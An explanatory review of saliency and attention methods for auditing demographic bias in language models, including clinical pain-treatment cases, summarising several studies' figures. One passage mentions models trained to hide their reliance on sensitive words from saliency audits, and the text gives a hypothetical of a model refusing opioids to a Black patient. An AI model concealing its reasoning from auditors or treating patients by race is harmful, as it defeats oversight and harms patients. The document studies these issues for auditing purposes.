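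A second experiment used 140 original cases, five ethnicities and more models. Under the plain prompt, all five ethnicity words scored between +0.39 and +0.61 for Google's Gemini model. The positive score on "black" didn't mean that Gemini did better for Black patients than for others, because "asian" and "white" scored higher. Ordinary words also ranked highly. "Demonstrate" was the strongest word for both GPT-4o (−0.33, slightly stronger than "black") and Anthropic's Sonnet (−0.34, slightly stronger than "white"). These scores aren't a sign of bias, and the word probably occurs in cases that the models found difficult.

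The main example of hidden bias comes from Sonnet. When the prompt told the model to avoid bias, "black" scored −0.71. Benkirane and colleagues report that a longer prompt, which also asked the model to reason step by step, weakened this to −0.36 while accuracy stayed about the same. However, their results table assigns −0.36 to the word "demonstrate" and lists no ethnicity word among the top five for that prompt. "Black" may still have become less predictive, but the table doesn't show by how much.

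The team's separate analysis of the models' written explanations doesn't settle the matter either. The team converted each explanation into an embedding and measured how far it leaned toward masculine or feminine. On this measure, "someone is a nurse" scores 0.22 (feminine) and "father is a nurse" scores −0.08 (masculine). An explanation that merely repeats the patient's gender will therefore lean one way, whatever the reasoning behind it.

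The study's firmest evidence of bias comes from comparing answers. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on cases with a balanced mix of patients. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black patients than for patients of no stated ethnicity. Afterwards it was 2.4 points lower, although gaps between genders had become more even on the team's summary measures. Benkirane and colleagues list saliency maps of open models as future work, so their study is more an argument for trying saliency on clinical cases than a test of it.

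### A direct test on hate speech

The supporters' strongest evidence comes from outside medicine. Wang and colleagues asked whether high scores on descriptors occur in the same examples where changing the group changes the prediction. They used Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two collections of online comments in which human raters had marked the toxic ones. They selected comments that mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), and left out those with slurs, since a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

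Five models classified the comments. BERT and RoBERTa are older, smaller models that the team trained for the task. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are general text generators, which the team asked whether each comment was toxic, yes or no. The 16 scoring variants came from 11 methods: three attention-based methods, the gradient methods, DeepLIFT, occlusion, Kernel SHAP and two newer techniques that each worked with only one type of model. The gradient methods and DeepLIFT had two variants, a signed one that took the mean and one that took the L2 norm.

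For each comment x, the study compared the reliance score with individual unfairness (IU), which in symbols are:

reliance(x) = the aⱼ with the largest |aⱼ| among the descriptor tokens

IU(x) = | f(x) − [1 / (|G| − 1)] × Σ f(x with group g′) |

Here aⱼ is the saliency score of token j, f is the probability of the answer the model gave for the original comment, and G is the set of groups. The sum runs over every group g′ other than the one in the comment. The team averaged the correlations between the two over all groups and predicted answers, ignoring their signs. These are the averages for race in Civil Comments:

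| Scoring method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign dropped | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepLIFT, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
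| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Some saliency scores do detect biased predictions. Occlusion and the L2 variants did so for both models, and in most of the other combinations of model and bias that the team tried. But the result depends on the method. Kernel SHAP's 0.02 on Qwen3-4B is about what chance would produce with roughly a thousand comments in each calculation, so an auditor who chose it would have learned nothing about which predictions were biased.

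The correlations are also much lower for Qwen3-4B, the model closer to a clinical chatbot. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness, and a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10%.

Occlusion's good results are partly due to its similarity to the individual unfairness measure. Occlusion removes the descriptor and individual unfairness is measured by replacing it, so both depend on how the output responds to a change in the same word. The gradient results are more impressive because gradient methods don't use edited comments.

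Wang and colleagues suggest that the averaged variants perform poorly because the direction of each word's effect is hard to get right. L2 scores and individual unfairness both ignore direction, so the study supports L2 scores only as a way to find predictions that depend on race.

Some of the correlation may also come from the model's confidence. Both individual unfairness and the gradient of a probability shrink when the probability is close to zero or one. A high score on "Black" could therefore partly reflect the model's uncertainty about a comment, regardless of what the comment said about race. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation because normalising usually removes differences in overall size between examples. Scoring an unrelated word in the same comments would have tested it.

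### Saliency compared with asking a model

Another way to look for bias, which takes fewer resources, is to prompt a language model to judge the predictions. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, to judge Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on race-related comments. In one version, the judge classified each prediction by whether stereotypes had influenced it. In the other, it listed the five or ten words that had mattered most, and the prediction counted as biased if the list included a race word. The saliency method flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores.

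| Detector | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |

Unfairness is measured in percentage points of probability. The half of the predictions flagged by the gradient method contained about 98% of all the unfairness, calculated by multiplying each average by the number of predictions. When asked directly, GPT-OSS-120B flagged a tenth of the predictions, which contained about 17% of the unfairness. Qwen3-4B did worse than chance when asked directly, since the predictions it flagged were fairer than the rest. Asking for ten words instead of five made both judges less accurate.

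This is the best result for saliency in the study, and it shows how a method with a correlation of only 0.32 can be useful. Most of the 4,000 predictions hardly changed when the race changed, and the gradient scores were good at identifying those, though less good at ranking the rest. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who had to say whether a stereotype had influenced an answer, a slightly different question from whether another race would have changed its probability. Neither judge is among today's strongest models.

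### Choosing between models

A hospital comparing two models might choose the one with lower scores on patient descriptors. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on BERT and Qwen3-4B, and on versions of each that they had tried to make fairer, for example by balancing the training data or telling the model to avoid stereotypes. They ranked the versions by average reliance, measured on one set of comments (500 for race and gender, 200 for religion), and compared the ranking with individual unfairness on another set.

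No scoring method did this reliably. Measuring individual unfairness on the first set of comments was a better guide, and it ranked the versions of the text generators perfectly. A perfect ranking is less impressive with only four versions of each generator, but the saliency methods fell short on the same easy task. They also usually took more computation. Wang and colleagues advise against using saliency scores to choose models. They suggest that making a model fairer also changes how its scores behave, so a given score doesn't mean the same thing in two models.

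The team also tried to predict gaps in accuracy and error rates between groups from differences in reliance, but did no better than chance. Individual unfairness on the first set of comments didn't predict these gaps either. A model can respond strongly to descriptors and still be wrong equally often for each group, so a hospital that cares about error rates has to measure them directly.

### Training a model to rely less on descriptors

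If high reliance signals bias, lowering it during training might reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

L_task measures errors in classifying comments, L_debias is the average reliance on descriptor tokens, and α sets the weight on L_debias. The team chose α using a measure that combined accuracy and fairness. They could not use DeepLIFT or Kernel SHAP to measure reliance, because training needs a score that is easy to differentiate.

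The penalty reduced several kinds of bias in BERT and RoBERTa. It most consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false negatives, which are toxic comments that a model lets through. With integrated gradients as the penalty, for instance, BERT's false-negative gap between racial groups fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But in the same experiment, the gap in overall accuracy grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points.

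Counterfactual data augmentation, a standard remedy that trains the model on extra comments with the groups swapped, had similarly mixed effects. It cut BERT's average individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 but raised the gap in false negatives from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Combining the two remedies reduced individual unfairness to 0.001, but Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for that combination, and a model that assigned every comment the same probability would also score close to zero.

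These results indirectly support the claim that saliency can detect demographic bias. If the scores on descriptors were unrelated to how the model used those words, lowering the scores should not have changed how it treated the groups.

But training a model to have low scores might hide its bias instead of removing it. Earlier researchers had shown this was possible by deliberately training models to hide their use of sensitive words. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their first test on versions of BERT trained with the penalty for race. Attention weights became much worse at finding biased predictions, especially when the penalty itself had used attention. Integrated gradients also got worse after training with gradient-based penalties. Occlusion and the other L2 scores remained effective. This is reassuring about models whose developers tried to make them fairer, but the team didn't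 test a model whose developer was trying to deceive an auditor, and they warn that their findings may not hold under deliberate manipulation.

### How to choose a method, and who reads the scores

A common way to choose a scoring method is to delete the words it ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls, since a large fall suggests that the scores are faithful. For Qwen3-4B, the averaged form of integrated gradients did better than the L2 form on this test (14.2 against 12.3) but far worse at finding biased predictions (0.04 against 0.25). Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two measures across methods. The deletion test covers every word in the text and removes words instead of replacing them, so a method can do well on it and still give the descriptor the wrong score. Results on swapped descriptors are a better guide to choosing a method for an audit.

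Reliance scores can still detect bias when the list of descriptors is incomplete. The team recalculated reliance for gender using only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", while still measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The scores detected biased predictions almost as well as before, which is encouraging for clinical notes, where pronouns are often the main sign of a patient's gender.

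A saliency method that works well as an automatic bias detector may not help people see the bias. In a small study, annotators looked at explanations of 48 correct predictions and rated how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw unsigned occlusion scores and 0.40 when they saw attention weights. The correlation was only 0.12 for L2 input times gradient, although it was one of the best automatic detectors for Qwen3-4B and annotators found its explanations the easiest to interpret. With so few examples, the exact order of the methods is uncertain, but an easy-to-read heatmap doesn't necessarily help people detect bias.

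### Agreement with human readers

Researchers often judge saliency scores by whether they highlight the words a person would choose. Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and attention in this way. They trained BERT to recognise text that expresses gender stereotypes. Three crowd workers then highlighted the words that made each text stereotypical. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that both the method and the workers selected divided by the number that either selected.

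On 1,328 texts where at least two workers agreed on some words, agreement with the workers was 32% for LIME, 37% for integrated gradients and 38% for SHAP and attention. On the 540 texts where all three workers agreed, it ranged from 12% for SHAP to 26% for integrated gradients. Combining several methods barely helped, and the best combination reached 38.2%.

SHAP, integrated gradients and attention selected almost the same words, with overlaps of 93% to 96%, while LIME's overlap with them was about 66%. The high agreement is weak evidence that the three found the words the model used, because all of the methods selected more words per text than the human readers did, and methods that each select most of a short text will overlap even if they are inaccurate.

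More than 95% of the words the methods selected had no explicit gender, and pronouns were rarely among them. This could mean that the classifier recognised stereotypes from words about character and social roles, as the human readers mostly did. But Jeyaraj and Delany ignored the scores given to stopwords, very common words that language software often discards. Standard stopword lists include "he" and "she", so an audit that copied this step could miss the influence of gendered pronouns.

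The study measures how plausible the scores look to people, not how faithfully they reflect the model's behavior, and a biased model may rely on words that no reader would highlight. The study's comparison of tasks is more useful here. Agreement with human readers was between 44% and 65% for hate speech, where a few strong words often determine the label, and 12% or less for film reviews.

### From comments to prescriptions

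The hate-speech findings should apply best to clinical questions of the same form. Qwen3-4B answered yes or no about a short text containing a descriptor, much as a model does in Q-Pain, and an auditor can calculate reliance and individual unfairness for the fracture case with the same formulas. The findings also held in a smaller sentiment test on 1,000 tweets and in models that weren't trained to align with human values, so they don't depend entirely on one task or one kind of training.

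Saliency will probably work less well in a clinic, though. A comment about Muslims often has the group as its subject, and a model must consider the group to decide whether the comment is an attack, whereas the demographic descriptor in a medical note is one detail among dozens. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with hidden passwords showed that irrelevant words receive more of the total score as a text gets longer. The film review results in Jeyaraj and Delany's study also suggest that the scores look less convincing when no single word decides the answer, as is usual in clinical cases.

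Wang and colleagues tested generators with up to eight billion parameters. They excluded models that reason in writing before they answer, because the scores then fell mainly on the reasoning rather than the original text. For example, such a model might read "Black woman", write that the patient may be seeking drugs, and then refuse the opioid. Because the refusal follows from the written sentence, "Black" could receive a low score even though it prompted that sentence. Many current models reason this way, and none of the evidence in this section covers them.

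For a model that answers directly, the most defensible use of saliency is to choose cases for closer inspection. An auditor could first check on a few hundred clinical pairs that L2 gradient scores rise with individual unfairness, then score a larger set of notes and swap the descriptors only in those with the highest scores. This could save a lot of work on real notes, where someone has to find and rewrite every name, pronoun and family detail before the swap makes sense, but not on templates like Q-Pain's, where swapping groups takes one extra run.

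## The case for attention as evidence of where bias arises

Attention is the only operation in a language model that moves information from one token's position to another. The model produces its answer about the fracture patient at the last position in the prompt, while the word "Black" is near the beginning. If "Black" changed the answer, its influence must have travelled through attention, either directly or by way of other words. Supporters of attention analysis treat the attention weights as a record of how that influence reached the answer. Unlike a saliency score, which is assigned only to an input word, an attention weight also belongs to a particular layer, so it might show where inside the model a bias arises.

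The value of attention weights as evidence of bias depends heavily on how an auditor reads them. In Wang and colleagues' hate-speech test, the weights were among the best indicators of biased predictions for BERT but much less useful for Qwen3-4B.

### Queries, keys and values

A model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer starts with a list of numbers for every token position, and in the first layer this list is the token's embedding. The layer multiplies each list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. One position's query and another's key determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information itself. For the whole prompt, the calculation is:

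A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

output = A × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. The mask M stops each position from receiving information from later ones. The softmax turns each position's scores into attention weights that add up to one, and the position's output is the average of the values under those weights.

In this example with invented numbers, the last token of the fracture prompt has the query (1, 2), and we consider only three of the earlier words.

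| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.10 |
| woman | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| fracture | (1, 3) | 7 | 4.95 | 0.85 |

The last position receives 10% of the value of "Black", 5% of the value of "woman" and 85% of the value of "fracture".

Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called an attention head. Llama 2's seven-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,024 separate attention weights connect the last token to "Black". The layer adds the combined output of its heads to the numbers already at each position, which is called a residual connection. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

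### From 1,024 weights to one comparison

Auditors usually start from the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. They take the weight from that token to the descriptor and average it over the heads of a layer:

ā(layer) = (1/H) × Σ A(last token, descriptor), summed over the H heads

This gives one number per layer. The auditor does the same for the other prompt in the counterfactual pair, subtracts, and repeats this over many cases. If "Black" has an average weight of 0.030 in layer 24 and "white" has 0.020, the last position attends more to the descriptor when the patient is Black. Both weights would be high for a 200-token prompt, where an equal split gives each token 0.005. But an attention weight is never negative, so the comparison can't show whether "Black" made the opioid more or less likely.

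The average also misses indirect routes. By the upper layers, the position that began as "moaning" may contain information about the patient's race, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on "Black". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace such routes back to the input. Both begin by averaging the attention weights across each layer's heads and replacing the resulting matrix W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. The second term represents the residual connection, through which a position keeps its earlier contents.

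Take a model with two layers and a prompt with three tokens. After this adjustment, the (invented) weights are:

| Receiving position | From "Black" | From "moaning" | From last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "Black" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "moaning" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Layer 1, last token | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, last token | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from the last token back to "Black", then adds the products, which gives 0.05 × 1.00 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.185. More than half of this total comes from the path through "moaning", which the layer 2 weight on "Black" does not include.

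Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could pass from one end to the other. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, so the three paths carry 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05, a total of 0.40. In deeper models, paths share pipes, and a maximum-flow algorithm has to keep each pipe within its capacity. Abnar and Zuidema report that the computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a note multiplies it by 16.

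"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Blanking out each word in turn showed how much it affected the prediction. In the top layer, the rank correlation between this effect and the attention scores was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement is large, but the model was tiny and the task had an obvious decisive word. On DistilBERT, a larger ready-made model that classified the sentiment of sentences, none of the three had a correlation with input gradients above 0.14.

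In models that pass information only forwards, every later position can draw on the earliest tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that attention rollout and attention flow will both favour those tokens unless the user corrects for this. Patient descriptors usually come early in clinical prompts, so these methods may overstate their influence. Comparing the two prompts of a counterfactual pair should remove some of the distortion, because the descriptor is in the same place in both. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends attention flow to these forward-only models.

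### Gendered words in biographies

An early and influential use of attention to study bias came from outside medicine. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from 28 options, including nurse, physician and surgeon. One classifier was a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes words in sequence. Its prediction depended on a sum of the words' representations, weighted by a single set of attention weights. With no heads or layers to combine, these weights were much easier to read than a modern model's.

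De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from biographies would stop an occupation classifier from using gender. They first trained a similar network to guess gender from the edited biographies, and it was right 68% of the time. The words that received the most total attention were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The team then examined the attention weights on these words in the occupation classifier. For every occupation, "women" received more attention when the classifier was trained on the edited biographies than when it was trained on the originals. The team concluded that the classifier was using such words as substitutes for the missing pronouns.

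This comparison is better evidence than a single heatmap because the weights change in the direction the explanation predicts. Still, the classifier also gave weight to "women" for occupations where it was about equally accurate for both genders. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this to mean a classifier can use gender without producing a gap in accuracy.

The classifier trained without pronouns gave "she" even more attention at test time than the other classifier did, although its training data never included the word. The team attributes this to the word embeddings, which were trained separately and already linked "she" to gendered words that were in the classifier's training data.

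They also swapped the gender words in biographies with first names removed, which changed the network's predicted occupation for 4.6% of them. This shows that those words influenced some predictions, but the team didn't check whether attention was higher in the biographies whose predictions changed.

### Layers that favour one person over another

In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) used attention to look for the layers where bias arises in language models. They wrote comparative prompts, which mention two people and ask a question that the text can't answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi on an app, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The prompts came from three general bias tests (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender). The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3, with 1.5 to 8 billion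 parameters.

Their bias ratio, b, is the probability of the more likely person divided by that of the other. To average over prompts, they convert it to a score:

bias score = average of exp(1 − b)

A higher score means less bias. The score is 1 when both people are equally likely, 0.37 when one is twice as likely as the other, and 0.05 when one is four times as likely.

Attention from the last token to the two people peaked in roughly the last third of the layers. The team's method, ATLAS, ranks the layers for each prompt by their average attention weight on the favoured person. In each of the top three layers, it multiplies the weights on that person by a factor λ between 0.01 and 1. It tries up to 11 values of λ and keeps the one that brings b closest to 1.

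The bias score rose for every model on every dataset. For GPT-J on questions about age, it went from 0.309 to 0.746. The abstract gives an average improvement of 0.28, but the paper's averages for each model (0.31 for GPT-J, 0.19 for GPT-2 XL, 0.17 for LLaMA 2 and 0.13 for LLaMA 3) have a mean of about 0.20. Perplexity, a measure of how fluent the text is, worsened by an average of 0.82% for GPT-J, the only model for which Adiga and colleagues report it.

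On GPT-J, editing the three layers with the most attention, or just the top one, reduced bias more than editing random layers, layers from the middle of the ranking or layers from the bottom. This held in every category of BBQ. These comparisons matter more than the improvement itself because they support the claim that the attention weights identify where an edit has more effect on the answer.

It is less certain that the stereotype arises in those places. The bottom layers give the favoured person the least attention, so multiplying their weights by λ removes very little. A fairer control would remove the same amount of attention everywhere. The late layers may also only copy a name that earlier layers already selected. In that case, cutting attention to "grandfather" would make that answer less likely even if the text stated that the grandfather was uncomfortable. Testing the edit on questions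 with a correct answer would show whether it affects stereotypes in particular or any answer taken from the prompt.

Ranking the layers by the difference in attention between the two people is closer to what an auditor would do with a counterfactual pair. Adiga and colleagues also tried this ranking and found it more intuitive, but it reduced bias less than ranking by attention to the favoured person alone.

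ATLAS has a further weakness. When a person's description takes several tokens, it uses only the first to rank the layers, although it later scales the attention to all of them. The paper's example splits "grandfather" into "grand" and "father". "Grandson" could begin with the same token, and because information moves only forwards through the text, the position of "grand" contains nothing about the token that follows. The first token of "African American" would be informative.

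The other weakness is that ATLAS chooses λ separately for each prompt to bring the bias ratio close to 1, and the bias score is calculated from the same ratio. The search starts at λ = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and stops when the ratio gets worse, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. ATLAS raised GPT-J's score on BBQ by 0.29, compared with about 0.20 for PASTA, an earlier method that increases attention to chosen words using a fixed set of heads, but part of ATLAS's larger gain may come from the per-prompt tuning. GPT-J also switched to the other person in 26% to 83% of prompts, depending on the category, so the edit often reversed a preference instead of just weakening it.

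ATLAS would need some redesign to work on the fracture case. Each prompt there describes one patient, and the answer is "yes" or "no" rather than a name in the text. The auditor would have to compare attention between two prompts and would need a measure other than the bias ratio to decide how far to scale attention.

### Heads that encode stereotypes

Averaging over a layer can hide one biased head among many ordinary ones. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, scored heads individually. They started from the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which measures whether a model's internal representations place stereotyped words such as "emotional" closer to female words than to male ones. They then attached a multiplier m to each head's output, with m = 1 for normal operation and m = 0 for a head that is switched off. A head's bias score is the slope of the SEAT result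 with respect to its multiplier:

bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

A positive score means that reducing an attention head's influence should weaken the stereotype. In the base version of BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores for gender, but most scores were close to zero.

These scores do not use attention weights, so the team could use the weights as a separate check. They took 500 Reddit forum sentences that each contained a gendered word and a matching stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and made a second version of each with the other gender. In one biased head, the normalised attention from "emotional" to the gendered word was 0.0167 for "women" and 0.0073 for "men". Across all the sentences, attention in BERT's biased heads was significantly higher for the stereotyped version (t = 3.18), while the other heads showed no significant difference. The team found the same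 pattern for gender in GPT-2 and for race in BERT.

Of the language-model studies here, this one comes closest to comparing attention on descriptors between groups. Its design also avoids the common mistake of treating any high attention weight as evidence of a stereotype. A high weight between "women" and "emotional" could come from a head that links descriptions to people for good reason, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, so only the change in weight between the two versions suggests a stereotype. That change averaged only about 0.14 standard deviations (t = 3.18, 500 pairs), too little to diagnose bias from one patient's note.

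The team then switched off heads in BERT:

| Heads switched off | SEAT (lower is less biased) | Pseudo-perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 3 with the lowest bias scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |

The control results match the theory's predictions, but about 90% of the measured bias remains with all 45 heads switched off. Yang, Duan and colleagues also used SEAT both to choose the heads and to judge the result, so they repeated the test with a measure based on the probabilities of "he" and "she". Switching off the top 20 heads lowered the association of gender with mathematics and the arts from 1.23 to 0.71, but the association with career and family barely changed, from 1.39 to 1.38.

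*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) followed up this line of work on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, examining the outputs of attention heads rather than their weights. D'Souza trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites using these outputs, and used Shapley values to find the heads that contributed most to its accuracy. The probe was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Removing about a fifth of the heads from its input reduced its accuracy to chance, as did removing about 5% of the individual neurons, the single numbers that make up the heads' outputs.

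Removing the most important neurons from the language models themselves hardly changed how often they favoured the stereotyped sentence in a pair. The rate fell from 55.97% to 55.85% for GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% for Llama, where 50% would mean no preference. A probe could also identify stereotypes with 73% accuracy from GPT-2's word embeddings, before any attention was applied. D'Souza suggests that the information reaches the output by many parallel routes, including the residual connections, so blocking a few has little effect. A head can therefore contain information about a stereotype without causing the model's biased answers.

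### Fitting attention to the effect of removing words

The best modern argument for attention accepts that a plain average over all attention heads is unreliable, because it mixes useful weights with the rest. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) start from the observation that heads do different jobs. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, for the length of a player's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two other heads gave high weights to apparently unrelated parts of the report.

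Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

score of a source = Σ θ(layer, head) × attention(layer, head), summed over all heads

A source is a word or sentence in the prompt, and the attention term is the total weight on its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Giving every θ the same value produces the plain average. To find better values, the team took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each, removing each token with 50% probability. They recorded the probability of the original answer for each version, then chose the θ values whose scores best predicted the changes in that probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new example afterwards requires no removals.

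The team tested AT2 on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell, and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than both average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as a method that removes words from every new example, which needed at least 32 runs for each one. Average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but that doesn't mean the attention weights contain no useful information. Learning the θ values from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as learning them from the task itself.

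AT2 judges attention weights by how well they predict the effect of removing a word. This answers much of the doubt about attention, including the well-known objection that the weights can change without changing the output. It also limits what supporters can claim, because the evidence that a word matters still comes from removing it, and attention is a way to predict the result with less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images.

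AT2 could be useful for models that reason in writing before they answer. Wang and colleagues had to leave these models out of their saliency tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, scoring parts of both the written reasoning and the original text. Because AT2 can measure influence on any passage the model writes, an auditor could first find the sentence of reasoning that most influenced the refusal of an opioid, then score the words of the medical note by their influence on that sentence.

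The tests covered question answering, summarisation and reasoning, and none of them measured the influence of demographic descriptors. This could matter a great deal because removing half of a note deletes diagnoses and test results, which probably affect the output much more than the word "Black" does. The fitted θ values may then give more weight to heads that track clinical facts than to heads that carry information about race. Auditors could instead fit θ to counterfactual pairs, using the change in log-odds when the descriptor changes, and check the predictions on cases left out of the fitting. As with saliency scores, this would save work on real notes but not on templates such as Q-Pain's.

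### Attention in clinical studies

No published clinical study appears to have compared attention weights on patient descriptors across groups, so there is no clinical finding for or against the method. The nearest work, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan et al., 2025), examined other parts of the model. It used activation patching, which replaces internal values during a run, on three open models and found that information about the patient's gender was concentrated in the MLP layers, while information about race was more spread out. Changing the gender information affected clinical predictions such as the risk of depression.

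This finding complicates an audit based on attention alone. Adiga and colleagues chose attention over MLP layers partly because it is easier to interpret, but attention weights might not show where a clinical model processes gender. Attention would still have to carry the result to the last position, so the weights might show the path the information took but not how the MLP layers had already changed it.

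*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* and *Tracing the Latent Threads* look for race in internal features and neurons, and also bypass attention weights. Other clinical audits examine only the output. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, for example, changing just the demographic header of a case shifted the diagnosis, but the study offers only hypotheses about how this happened inside the models.

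## The case against reading attention as an explanation

Critics of attention analysis accept that the word "Black" can affect a language model's answer about the fracture patient only through attention, but they dispute that the size of an attention weight shows how much a word contributed. The argument began in 2019 with three papers on recurrent neural networks, the older design that De-Arteaga and colleagues used for biographies. These models have only one or two attention layers, so their attention weights should be easier to interpret than a current language model's.

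### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions. Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to determine whether a patient had diabetes and the other to determine whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

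The first test ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by how much the output changed when the word was left out. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 1 if they put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages, with a range where the two classes differed:

| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leaving words out | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
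|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |

A tau of 0.42 means the rankings agree on the order of about 71% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletions are not a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words in a long text add noise to tau. But gradients and deletions generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, and the noise should have affected that comparison too.

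Attention weights may agree less with the gradients in a recurrent network because the representation at each word already contains information from the words around it. The simpler model processes each word separately before attention averages the results, and its weights agree much better with the gradients (last column of the table).

For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text and kept the rest of the model fixed. Many predictions hardly changed, even where the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model originally gave a lot of attention to "waste", which looks like a good reason for the verdict. The search moved that attention to "was", and the output stayed at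 0.01.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights tended to change the output, probably because a few words in the summary were near-conclusive evidence. A patient descriptor is unlikely to be that decisive in a question about pain relief, so an auditor has little reason to expect the same exception.

### Removing what the model attends to most

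Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in film, product and business reviews. In the main design, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer, but zeroing the highest weight changed the decision for only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Zeroing a random weight changed it even less often, so the weights do contain some information.

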